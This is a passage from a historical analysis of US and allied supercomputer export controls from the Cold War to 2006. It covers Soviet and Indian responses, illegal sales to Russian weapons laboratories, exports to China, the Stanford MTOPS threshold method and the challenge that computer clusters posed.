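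France's weapons designers eventually got supercomputers from a French manufacturer. After France gave up nuclear testing in 1996, they relied on simulation to guarantee their warheads, and CEA's weapons division developed two machines jointly with Bull, TERA 10 in 2005 and TERA 100 in 2010. CEA gives efficiency and sovereignty as the reasons. It says the simulation programme's computing power grew 20,000-fold between 1996 and 2010. The division still calls the results of its old nuclear tests irreplaceable, because no single laboratory experiment can check a complete weapon simulation. It had also used the last test series, in 1995–96, to try out a type of warhead that was less sensitive to errors in the models. The desire for independence in computing may go back partly to the refusal in 1965, but that was forty years before TERA 10, too early to explain much of the decision to work with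 Bull.

### The Soviet Union and CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep Western goods and technology from strengthening the Eastern bloc militarily. Until the mid-1980s the American government controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries, and the Commerce Department had to approve each sale. In their 1995 Stanford study, Goodman and colleagues judged that the policy had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" for high-performance computers, since there were few examples of the Soviet Union or other countries under the controls secretly obtaining and using them.

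That judgement covers whether the machines got through, but not how much worse Soviet weapons were as a result. The best evidence on the second question is in the 1994 chapter by Goodman and colleagues, because one of its Russian co-authors was Ivan Sofronov of Arzamas-16.

Soviet designers had to work with poor components. Their industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors when American manufacturers were putting more than a million on one, and it never managed a single-chip microprocessor as dense as Intel's 386. The designers tried to make up for slow parts by using many processors at once. The PS-2100, in series production from 1988, had up to 640. The El'brus 2 of 1985 had up to ten and performed 125 million instructions a second, making it very roughly comparable to the Cray-1, by then nine years old. A Soviet prototype of 1990, the MKP, reached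 a billion floating-point operations a second, while Cray's C90, from about the same time, reached sixteen billion.

The people who used these machines invested heavily in better models, algorithms and systems software. If a new method gives the same accuracy on a three-dimensional grid with cells twice as wide, and does no more work per cell, it needs only about a sixteenth of the computation. A laboratory using it could match the results of a rival with a computer sixteen times faster, at least until the rival adopted the method too.

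How far Soviet designers got this way is uncertain. The chapter reports, as the view of "the Russian party" alone, that these efforts were very successful for high-priority applications, and it notes that little about them had appeared in the West. The American co-authors may have had no way to check. Sofronov and his colleagues had an obvious interest in making their field look good, and they gave no example that an outsider could test. The claim is still plausible for nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union, like the United States, had hundreds of test results to check its codes against.

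CoCom was also only one cause of the Soviet lag. Soviet security rules forbade computer developers from using Western components. Goodman and colleagues attribute much of the rest of the lag to a cumbersome political and economic system and a weak manufacturing base. Even without CoCom, Soviet weapons laboratories might still have worked mostly on Soviet machines because their own government ordered it.

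Restrictions on computer exports may have hurt Soviet civil science more than weapons design. Russia had large collections of scientific data that researchers had never analysed properly because they lacked computers. A government short of computing power will usually give what it has to its weapons designers first, so a restriction on the whole country can hurt everyone else more. Still, Soviet weapons designers had to work harder to get results from slow machines, and the Stanford study counts it as a benefit to the United States when an adversary must spend more money and time to reach the same capability. On the published evidence, denial made Soviet weapons computing more expensive and steered it towards parallel machines and clever algorithms, but nobody has convincingly estimated the delay, if there was one.

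### India

In the late 1980s the United States allowed India to have a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting, with controls on who could use it and for what. India had already shown that it could make a nuclear device with its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Accounts differ on the year the Cray was installed, but every proposed date is more than a decade after that explosion and about a decade before India's tests of May 1998.

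The usual account is that Washington refused India's request for a larger Cray, which led the Indian government to set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune to build its own supercomputer. This is plausible, but the Plan Calcul shows that a domestic programme that starts soon after a refusal may have several other causes. By the early 1990s C-DAC was producing the PARAM, a parallel computer based on transputers, microprocessors from the British company Inmos that could be linked directly to one another.

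Building a parallel computer from transputers was far easier than anything the Soviet designers had attempted. Inmos and its successor had produced more than a million transputers, the main distributor had an office in India, and the same program could run unchanged on one transputer or a network of them. A buyer could easily connect several hundred, for a theoretical peak of several hundred million floating-point operations a second, compared with 160 million for the Cray-1. Goodman and colleagues saw no practical way to prevent buyers from doing this, because the communication links were built into each chip. As with Intel's parallel computer, the hard part was the software, so a PARAM could match a Cray's theoretical peak and still perform far worse on a real weather model.

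The PARAM made India less dependent on American supercomputers, but it still needed imported processors. There is no good public evidence that it contributed to India's 1998 nuclear tests. If American controls prompted the project, they redirected India's civil computing and left the country with engineers who knew how to build large computers from parts that were hard to control.

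## What happened to American computers sold to Russia and China in the 1990s?

After the Cold War, American companies could sell Russia and China much faster computers than before, and some ended up with weapons laboratories or military buyers. Several sellers later pleaded guilty, so these deliveries are much better documented than most Cold War cases. There is little record of what the buyers computed, and no good public evidence that any of these computers led to a better weapon.

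### The Convex proposal

In November 1995 Convex Computer Corporation, which Hewlett-Packard had recently bought, asked the Commerce Department for permission to sell three computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Two were for Arzamas-16, which had developed the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, and one was for the second design laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, reported the details in its article *Will U.S. Supercomputers Design Russian A-Bombs?* One Arzamas machine would perform 1,600 million operations a second and cost $1.5 million, and the other would perform 1,800 million and cost $2.6 million. The Chelyabinsk machine would perform 4,500 million and cost $3.8 million. IBM also applied to sell a computer to Arzamas-16.

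Convex said that the laboratories would use the computers to model pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. It also argued that the laboratories needed them for joint projects with American weapons laboratories, which the US Energy Department was paying for. An official who knew the contracts replied that none required a supercomputer, and an American weapons expert could not imagine the Russians refraining from using the machines for weapons work.

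In early summer 1996, Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, wrote to the American Energy Secretary to complain about the restrictions. He also asked about a larger Convex model, which could reach 22,275 MTOPS with all 64 processors. According to GAO's testimony to Congress in April 1997, he said this machine would help maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile, while the laboratories would use the smaller ones for civilian purposes.

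The U.S. government approved none of the sales. The Commerce Department returned the applications without action, saying it knew too little about how the laboratories would use the computers. This blocked the exports without formally refusing them. In December 1996 the State Department told the Russian ministry that the applications conflicted with American export policy, but by then both laboratories had obtained other American computers.

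### Silicon Graphics and IBM

Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sent four of its Challenge L systems to Chelyabinsk-70 in the autumn of 1996. Press reports cited by GAO put the total price at $650,000, about a sixth of what Convex had wanted for its one Chelyabinsk machine. Silicon Graphics had no export licence, which American rules required for any computer, however slow, if the exporter knew or had reason to know that the buyer would use it for work on nuclear explosives.

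Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said the Russians had told the company that the computers were for environmental science. The customer had used its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and McCracken said his company had been naive not to recognise it as a weapons laboratory. In the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*, the group's director, Gary Milhollin, argued that a company memo of January 1997 proved Silicon Graphics had known where the machines were going, because the memo gave the institute's official name. The memo proves only that the company knew the name, but the company could have looked it up in a 1995 Commerce Department handbook, which, as Robert Johnston points out, listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility.

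Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges in January 2003 and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine. BIS's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003) also records a civil penalty of $182,000, which covered illegal computer exports to Israel as well. The Commerce Department imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports to Russia but suspended it on condition of good behaviour.

USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reprints the Justice Department's account of the case. IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew that its customer was Arzamas-16, and began negotiating with the laboratory in early 1995 through a Russian company that acted as its agent. IBM planned to ship the computer from Germany, so it needed a German licence as well as an American one. In May 1996 the German government said it would not approve the export.

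Around that time, the subsidiary began separate talks with an affiliate of the agent over a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a fast switch. The subsidiary arranged for staff from Arzamas-16 to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold the affiliate sixteen of these computers, with two switches, for about $1.5 million. They went from an IBM site in Europe to a freight company in the Netherlands, and from there by truck to Arzamas-16 in early October. A week or two later, the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant a licence for the original machine. An employee of the subsidiary helped install the sixteen computers in November. The same buyer then ordered another RS/6000 for about $600,000, and it left the Netherlands by truck in February 1997.

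According to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the computers were for oil-field research. Prosecutors said that the parent company had done nothing wrong. On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to seventeen counts. It received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales, and a civil penalty of $171,000. As with Silicon Graphics, the Commerce Department suspended its ban on the subsidiary's exports.

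American officials might never have heard about either sale if Mikhailov had not boasted of the purchases in early 1997. Even then, the Russian ministry admitted to only one IBM computer. The New York Times reported that October that the number was sixteen, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*.

### What the Russian laboratories gained

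Mikhailov claimed that the Silicon Graphics computers were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. GAO thought the weapons laboratories' earlier computers were unlikely to have exceeded about 3,500 MTOPS and might have been considerably slower. It estimated that Chelyabinsk-70 could reach about 9,000 MTOPS by clustering its new machines, or about 14,000 if it added the other purchases Mikhailov had mentioned.

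The speed of the IBM computers is less certain. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* gives 10,000 MTOPS for the sixteen at Arzamas-16. But Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* had already given that figure in 1997, when the public knew about only one of the computers.

If Mikhailov's claim was right, the laboratory could halve the grid spacing in a two-dimensional simulation, but not quite in a three-dimensional one. The House select committee on China thought that complete three-dimensional models of a warhead required a million MTOPS, about 70 times even the 14,000 figure. John Pike, a defence analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told Miller that the IBM computers were powerful but far less so than the top machines, which could cost $50 million each.

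The guilty pleas establish that the computers reached both laboratories. The evidence of how they were used is mainly Russian statements. Officials told one of the sellers that the computers were for work on water pollution from radioactive substances, but later said publicly that they would help keep the nuclear arsenal reliable under the test ban. The second explanation is more believable, because Mikhailov had already asked Washington for a computer for that purpose. But he was describing a plan, and there is no public record of a weapons calculation on any of these machines.

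Russia refused to return the IBM computers, saying it had acquired them legally. It also claimed that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers in exchange for signing the test ban, but the Clinton administration denied this. In September 1999 the two governments announced that sixteen of the computers had moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre in Sarov, the laboratory's home town. By then Arzamas-16 had held them for almost three years. The announcement did not account for the seventeenth IBM computer or for the four at Chelyabinsk-70.

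### How many computers did China buy?

China bought far more American computers than the Russian laboratories did, and most of the sales were legal. Under rules that took effect in January 1996, an American company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China without a licence. The company had to find out for itself whether the buyer was civilian.

The House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, often called the Cox Committee, counted exports of computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more. It found that 23 had gone to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and that companies planned to send another 434 in the first three quarters of 1998. The government had also approved licences for 23 computers between 1994 and 1998. The committee added these figures and concluded that China "may have received" 603 American high-performance computers since 1996.

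That total may be too high, because most of it consists of planned shipments and some of the licences date from before 1996. It also leaves out computers that were below 2,000 MTOPS when they left the United States and that their owners later upgraded, so it may instead be too low. Robert Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that China had acquired hundreds of fast computers in this way.

Few of the 603 were supercomputers by the standards of their time. About 77 per cent of those exported were below 4,000 MTOPS, while an ordinary desktop computer in 1997 reached roughly 200. According to Commerce Department figures quoted by Diamond, 46 machines sold to China between January 1996 and March 1997 were worth $17.5 million, or about $380,000 each. The two most powerful American computers that the committee knew of in China were rated at around 10,000 MTOPS, and the government had licensed them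 in 1998.

China said that it had bought the computers through normal trade for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and other scientific work. Many probably were used that way, but the committee found that organisations developing missiles, spacecraft, submarines and military aircraft had also obtained American machines. By November 1998, American officials had managed to check the location of only one exported computer.

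### The Sun computer in Changsha

The best-documented diversion in China involved a single Sun Microsystems computer. Sun's reseller in Hong Kong sold it to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 1996. Before delivery, somebody resold it to a buyer called the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, in Hunan province, and it went straight there in March 1997. The reseller assured Sun that the buyer was a college under the Ministry of Education, in "Wuhan Province", but Wuhan is a city in Hubei, the province north of Hunan.

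A Commerce Department official became suspicious and asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any military connection. Later the ministry said that no such institute existed, that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious, and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation. Yuanwang reportedly belonged to the government commission for defence science and industry. The ministry also claimed that Sun had known about the company's military ties.

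Chinese officials declined to help recover the computer, but it was back in the United States by 6 November 1997. Other accounts of the buyer differ. Diamond says the machine went to a weapons laboratory run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* refers only to a military end-user. All agree that a military organisation had the computer, and the dates suggest it kept it for about eight months. None describes what the organisation used it for. This case and the Russian ones helped persuade Congress to tighten the rules in November 1997.

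An earlier case had a more direct link to nuclear work. In 1996, New World Transtechnology, a small Texas company, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting controlled computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992. The court fined it $10,000. The committee's account does not include the computers' speed or what the factory made, so the computers may have had nothing to do with weapons design.

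### Did China use American computers to design warheads?

The Cox Committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but acknowledged that there was little information on how China used them for any military purpose. The public report left out classified material, so the committee may have had better evidence than it published. As published, the judgement rests largely on China's motives and opportunities. China had a weapons programme, had agreed to stop testing and had bought hundreds of suitable machines that nobody was checking.

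The committee was especially worried that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help China exploit stolen American warhead designs without further tests. One of the stolen designs was for the W-88, a compact thermonuclear warhead for submarine missiles.

The main published criticism came from Stanford University. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) objected to the committee's inflammatory language and to accusations it made with little or no support, though they acknowledged that some of the evidence might still be secret. This Johnston is Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist. The critique has no chapter on computer exports, but Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had consulted for Los Alamos during the war, discussed computers in his chapter on nuclear weapons.

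Panofsky accepted that fast computers could speed up China's weapons development, but noted that the United States had developed the W-88 on much less powerful computers than those on open sale in 1999. This is a good answer to the claim that China needed American supercomputers to build modern warheads, but a weaker answer to the committee, which had itself said that designers did not need them. The committee was concerned about a country that could no longer test its weapons, whereas the designers of the W-88 could test theirs.

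Panofsky also argued that fielding a new type of warhead without nuclear tests would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, whatever design information China had stolen. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, went further and said that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on another country's codes. The critics are more convincing than the committee on this point. Even the United States could not yet trust simulation alone for a new design, so China could hardly have done so with 10,000-MTOPS computers.

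The committee's more modest claim, that such computers could help assess small changes to warheads China had already tested, is reasonable. No published evidence shows that China used American computers for this. The computers also arrived too late to have contributed much to the designs China tested, because its last nuclear test was in July 1996, when the large purchases were only beginning.

### The JH-7 fighter-bomber

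Some accounts suggest that China used an American supercomputer to design the Xi'an JH-7, a two-seat fighter-bomber. The online magazine Domino Theory describes the public evidence as circumstantial, but adds that, according to one academic paper, Chinese engineers later bragged about doing it. The article does not name the paper, so readers cannot check who the engineers were, which computer they meant or what they calculated on it.

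The dates make the claim doubtful for the original aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it first flew in late 1988 or early 1989, and a small number had reached the Chinese navy by the early 1990s. The designers must have settled its basic shape long before the computer sales of 1996–98. Domino Theory gives 2004 as the year the aircraft entered service, but according to Wikipedia's *Xi'an JH-7*, that was when the improved version, the JH-7A, did. Engineers could have used imported computers on the improved version, or an American machine bought in the 1980s on the original, but no named source confirms either.

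The argument that the JH-7's designers used a supercomputer rests partly on the difficulty of the calculations. Domino Theory explains that Chinese designers had relied on wind tunnels and the performance of earlier aircraft, and that computing the airflow was very demanding. A fast computer would certainly have saved them time. But Lockheed's specialists thought a minicomputer would have been just enough for the F-117A, so the quality of the JH-7 does not prove that its designers had a supercomputer. If the engineers did boast of using one, that would be evidence that they used it, but it would not show how much it improved the aircraft.

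### The sale to Israeli universities

In November 1994 the United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer rated at 5,225 MTOPS to a network of Israeli universities, together with an IBM machine rated at 6,796 and several smaller computers. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes how five federal agencies argued for months over the Cray. The Commerce and State Departments supported the sale, while the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the arms control agency at first voted against it. In 1989 the government had refused Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, one of the universities in the network, because it did research on nuclear-capable missiles. The Energy Department eventually accepted the Cray but voted against the smaller computers, because it thought a university could hide weapons work more easily on its own machine than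 on a shared one. Cray promised that its staff would have access to the computer at all times, though they would not watch it constantly. An official who opposed the sale thought the safeguards were worthless on a network that so many people could use. The conditions also allowed the Israelis to design aircraft on the Cray, and he doubted that even an expert could distinguish those airflow calculations from work on missiles. The article documents the approval but gives no evidence that the computers were delivered or used for weapons work.

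## How were export limits on computers set, and did they work?

Most of the American computers that reached China in the late 1990s went there legally, because in January 1996 the Clinton administration had raised the speed above which a sale needed a licence. The administration relied heavily on the 1995 Stanford study, whose researchers had tried to reduce the choice of a limit to a calculation that anyone could repeat. But the study's own forecast implied that the main limit for China would be out of date by about 1997.

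### From a list of machines to a number

In the early 1980s Japanese companies began to compete with American makers of the fastest computers, so the United States could no longer withhold such machines by itself. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. For the first seven years, according to Goodman and colleagues, they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest computers. The U.S. government published no rules. The Commerce Department dealt informally with the few manufacturers affected and applied the controls to any new model that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second. Manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that their Japanese rivals faced less strict controls.

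In 1988, Congress required a published definition of a supercomputer. The Commerce Department first proposed a threshold of 160 million operations a second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, which was by then twelve years old. In 1991, the United States and Japan settled on 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and each gained 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

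Companies now knew where the limit was, but it did not change as chips became faster. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was building workstations that counted as supercomputers under the rule, and when President Clinton visited the company, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled on 1,500 in talks with Japan. The new limit took effect in February 1994, and a year later the administration began another review, which included the Stanford study.

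### The three premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit on computer exports makes sense only if three premises are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require very fast computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems, except perhaps in a severely degraded form.
2. Some countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military ability to pursue such problems.
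3. Fast computers have features that make it possible to control who gets them.

If either of the first two premises is false, there is no reason to have a limit. For instance, a country that cannot manufacture an advanced fighter gains little from a computer that could help design one. If the third premise is false, the limit may be desirable but nobody can enforce it. The third premise also requires that the targeted countries have no other good source of fast computers, such as their own industry.

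The researchers thought all three premises had held during the Cold War. They also noted that the first premise assumes a single number, such as an MTOPS rating, can describe both what a computer offers and what a problem requires. A single number was convenient for officials, but it poorly describes a problem that depends mainly on communication between computers, as many military command systems do.

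### How the method produced a limit

The researchers first set a floor, the speed below which controls are futile. They based it on the fastest computer whose spread the government could not realistically prevent. To judge whether a computer's spread could be prevented, they considered its power, size and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold them directly or through dealers, and how easily an owner could add processors. A company knows where its room-sized supercomputers are because it installs and services them, but it has little idea what has become of several thousand small servers sold through dealers. The researchers allowed two years from a product's launch for machines to spread beyond the maker's knowledge, since by then the first buyers would be replacing theirs and selling the old ones.

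They then checked the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern could already make and the fastest they could buy elsewhere. The higher of the two speeds was the floor, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

The ceiling was the speed of the fastest computer on sale, which exceeded 100,000 MTOPS in 1995. A higher limit would have controlled nothing. Any limit between the floor and the ceiling was enforceable, at least in theory, and policymakers still had to choose one.

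A cautious government could set the limit at the floor, the lowest speed it was able to control. Alternatively, it could base the limit on what people needed the computers for. Goodman and colleagues gathered estimates of the minimum speed for various military applications and looked for clusters. One group of research and development applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including some weather forecasting and battlefield surveillance, started at about 10,000. A limit just below 7,000 would withhold computers for both groups. It would also let American companies sell everything between 5,000 and 7,000, with little harm to security if few important applications fell in that range. A limit of 12,000 would have allowed exports of computers fast enough for the least demanding applications in both groups, perhaps for few extra sales.

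The answer would soon be out of date. The minimum computing speed needed for a fixed problem tends to fall, while the speed of uncontrollable machines keeps rising. Once uncontrollable machines are fast enough for an application, a limit can no longer keep it out of reach. The researchers expected the speed of these machines to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The first figure is above the start of the 7,000 group, and the second is well above the start of the 10,000 group. Unless new and more demanding applications appeared, the case for controls would weaken each year, and the researchers wanted the government to redo the calculation at least every twelve months.

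### The four tiers

The administration sorted countries into four tiers for the rules of January 1996. It considered whether a country had weapons programmes of concern, belonged to international control agreements and enforced its own export controls. It also considered the country's relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions and its record with earlier licences. The table's descriptions and limits come from GAO's reports of 1998 and December 2000.

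| Tier | Countries | Licence needed from January 1996 | Licence needed from August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never | Never |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia, South Africa, some of Central Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 45,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, most of the Middle East and North Africa | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Above 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
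| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Exports almost entirely barred | No change |

The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 came from the Stanford analysis. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers did not come from that study, which had called anything below 4,000 MTOPS uncontrollable, and officials could neither explain the limit to GAO nor produce any record of how they had chosen it. There is still a reasonable case for a lower military limit as a way to make purchases harder, and that case does not depend on the study's floor. A company that knowingly sells to a weapons laboratory risks prosecution, so the laboratory has to buy through intermediaries, which takes time and costs money.

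The number of licences fell quickly under the new rules. Commerce approved 395 licences for fast computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997, while exports of machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more rose to 3,330 in 1997. After the sales to Russian and Chinese weapons organisations became public, Congress passed a law in November 1997 that required companies to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another department, such as Defense or Energy, objected in writing within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence. The law kept the 7,000 limit but gave officials a chance to stop sales of computers well below it.

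Congress also made the president justify each later increase, and a higher notification level could take effect only 180 days after he reported it. So although the licence limit for China and Russia rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, companies still had to give notice of sales above 12,500 MTOPS until the following February.

| In force from | Civilian buyers in Russia and China | Military buyers in Russia and China |
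|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | Adjusted peak performance replaces MTOPS | Adjusted peak performance replaces MTOPS |

The administration had raised the civilian limit to 20,000 MTOPS before the August 2000 change. From 1996 to 2000, the civilian limit quadrupled and the military limit rose fourteenfold.

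### Were these machines really uncontrollable?

GAO thought in 1998 that the administration had relied on weak evidence when it loosened the controls. The Stanford study called the cost of controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS intolerable but never calculated it. Its criteria were also vague. For example, the number of machines at which tracking became difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand.

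GAO found few other suppliers. American companies and their foreign subsidiaries dominated the market. Of the three Japanese companies competing with them worldwide, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third gave no usable figures. One German company had made several sales to tier 3 countries. American officials believed that the computers these countries built themselves were slower than the new civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS. They estimated that China's reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and one official said that Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. China claimed 13,000 for its latest model, but the officials could not confirm it.

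Commerce replied that this kind of search was a relic of the Cold War. It argued that American computers spread everywhere in a global market, so it hardly mattered whether foreign companies made them too. Its Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, also said that the Stanford forecast had proved correct. But the bureau described the forecast as predicting that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, while the study had predicted this for machines of about 7,000 MTOPS.

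GAO's export figures partly support each side. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sold 220 fast computers to tier 3 countries, or about ten a month. Officials could have reviewed that many sales, and the 1997 law soon required them to. Resale was harder to control. Another 3,747 machines went to tiers 1 and 2, and German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules. Hong Kong was in tier 2, so a dealer there could import a 10,000-MTOPS computer without a licence, while nearby buyers in China could not.

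The amount of resale is unknown. GAO also asked the agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, and they provided none. In 1998, the claim that the government could not control these machines was therefore more a plausible forecast than an established fact. GAO did not claim to know the right limit, either. Its witness, Harold Johnson, told senators at the hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) that his office had assessed only how the administration made its decision and whether it had enough information.

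### Clusters of ordinary computers

The Stanford researchers warned about clusters of ordinary computers in 1995 but gave them little weight in their figures. In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. In December 2000 GAO concluded that the export control system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop anyone from linking many slower ones.

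Officials chose the August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS by looking at what computer companies were about to sell. The industry expected a new processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS that autumn, computers with four of these at about 24,000, and an eight-processor model at 26,000, widely available in early 2001. The limit was set just above the eight-processor model. A buyer in China could therefore import three of the four-processor computers without a licence and connect them, for a nominal total of 72,000 MTOPS, more than twice the limit.

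That total exaggerates the cluster's useful performance. GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, since the calculation ignores the time they spend distributing work and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that ratio applies to machines with equal ratings, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster would do the work of a purpose-built computer rated at about 23,000, which was legal to export anyway. But on suitable problems, a cluster's owner could make up for the inefficiency by buying more computers, and networking them added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost.

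Two of the three weapons laboratories that GAO consulted, Los Alamos and Livermore, differed somewhat on how hard it was to build and use clusters. Los Alamos officials said that people in China, India and many other countries knew how to build them, but stressed that running them was harder. A busy computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data between disks, networks and archives. Commercial supercomputers came with software for this, and without it staff had to do the work by hand. Livermore's analysis concluded that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". It acknowledged the extra labour but gave it less weight, because skilled workers were plentiful and cheap in China and India. It also found that programming a cluster was no different from programming most other parallel computers, and that universities worldwide taught the necessary skills.

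Neither laboratory thought the work would stop a determined government. A weapons institute that runs a few large simulations for months at a time also has an easier job than a centre with hundreds of users.

Clusters could not replace every controlled machine. Some problems cannot be split into parts for separate computers to work on at the same time, and some battlefield calculations must be done too quickly for a cluster to be practical. The Defense Department was still worried about traditional supercomputers with specialised processors and very fast connections to memory. Industry experts thought companies sold about 300 of these a year worldwide, few enough to track. The president's August 2000 report to Congress also said that a few applications still needed traditional machines, but did not name them.

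### Attempts to repair the system

GAO collected twelve ideas for dealing with the problem, but most would not have stopped a buyer from building a cluster by linking several computers that each fell below the limit. One such idea was to base the limit on the number of processors, which would have spared officials from revising it whenever chips became faster, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. Another was to tie the limit to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which would also have kept it up to date.

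Another proposal, from the Stanford researchers' 1998 study, was to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors, instead of its speed when sold. This would have closed the loophole that let a company sell a four-processor computer with three slots empty for the customer to fill. It would not have prevented the customer from connecting two such computers.

Controls on network equipment would have dealt with clusters more directly. But factories in many countries made that equipment and sold it cheaply, and government and industry experts thought it would be extremely difficult to restrict, except perhaps for some of the most advanced products. Software was no easier to control. Livermore noted that some of the programs used in clusters were free on the internet, and the owners of the most sensitive military codes already guarded them closely.

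Defense officials were considering a limit based on how fast data could move between a computer's processor and its main memory. This would have distinguished specialised supercomputers from ordinary machines, so the government could have stopped trying to control exports of the ordinary ones and concentrated on the machines it could still withhold.

GAO wanted a panel of experts to compare the options, and asked the Defense Department to plan what it would do if other countries got the computing power. The Energy Department agreed to the panel. Commerce and Defense accepted most of what GAO said about clusters and MTOPS, but called the panel unnecessary because they were already studying the matter. When GAO asked for documents about that work, neither department supplied any.

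Adjusted peak performance replaced MTOPS in 2006 but did not solve the problem either, because it in effect exempted clusters joined by ordinary networks. The new rules were at least less misleading, since they no longer implied that officials could control such clusters.

### Which premise failed first?

The third premise, that governments could control the machines, failed gradually, starting with the slowest computers. The Commerce Department stopped trying to control the first personal computers in January 1985, because factories around the world were making them by the million. Workstations passed the supercomputer limit in the early 1990s, and clusters had passed it by 1999. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded in 1998 that hardware controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". GAO judged them more harshly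 in 2000, but both assessments could be right if controls still worked for the small market in specialised supercomputers.

By August 2000, officials were setting export limits almost entirely according to which computers were about to go on sale. The president's report that month was supposed to cover every significant military use of the computers he was releasing from controls. GAO counted 172 military applications that American users had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The report included only 22 of the 172. Many of the others may have needed much less computing power than their machines had, but the administration had not argued this for particular applications. It had raised the limit because faster computers were coming to market.

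The second premise was untested rather than disproved. Russia and China clearly had the expertise to use fast computers for some weapons work, but beyond nuclear weapons, nobody in the government had established which countries could use them for which purposes. The Stanford researchers asked the national security agencies for this information and received few answers, and the Defense Department told GAO that nobody had instructed it to assess the threat before the 1996 change.

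The first premise was the weakest from the beginning, at least for the purpose officials mentioned most. American designers had produced several generations of nuclear weapons on computers slower than the 1991 limit of 195 MTOPS, so the premise was false for basic warhead design even before clusters existed. Commerce disputed this premise in 1998 when it denied that computers were a choke point. Its argument did not depend on clusters, and would have applied even if the government could have tracked every machine.

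The premise was much stronger for countries that had stopped testing. The House committee put the computing needed for complete three-dimensional models of a warhead at a million MTOPS, about fourteen times the nominal rating of the best clusters GAO described and 36 times the limit of August 2000. For this purpose alone, all three premises could still have been true of China in 2000 if the limit had been several times higher. But that limit would have depended on clusters improving slowly, and clusters were built from the same processors whose rising speed had already forced officials to abandon every earlier limit.

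## Could anyone check how an exported computer was used?

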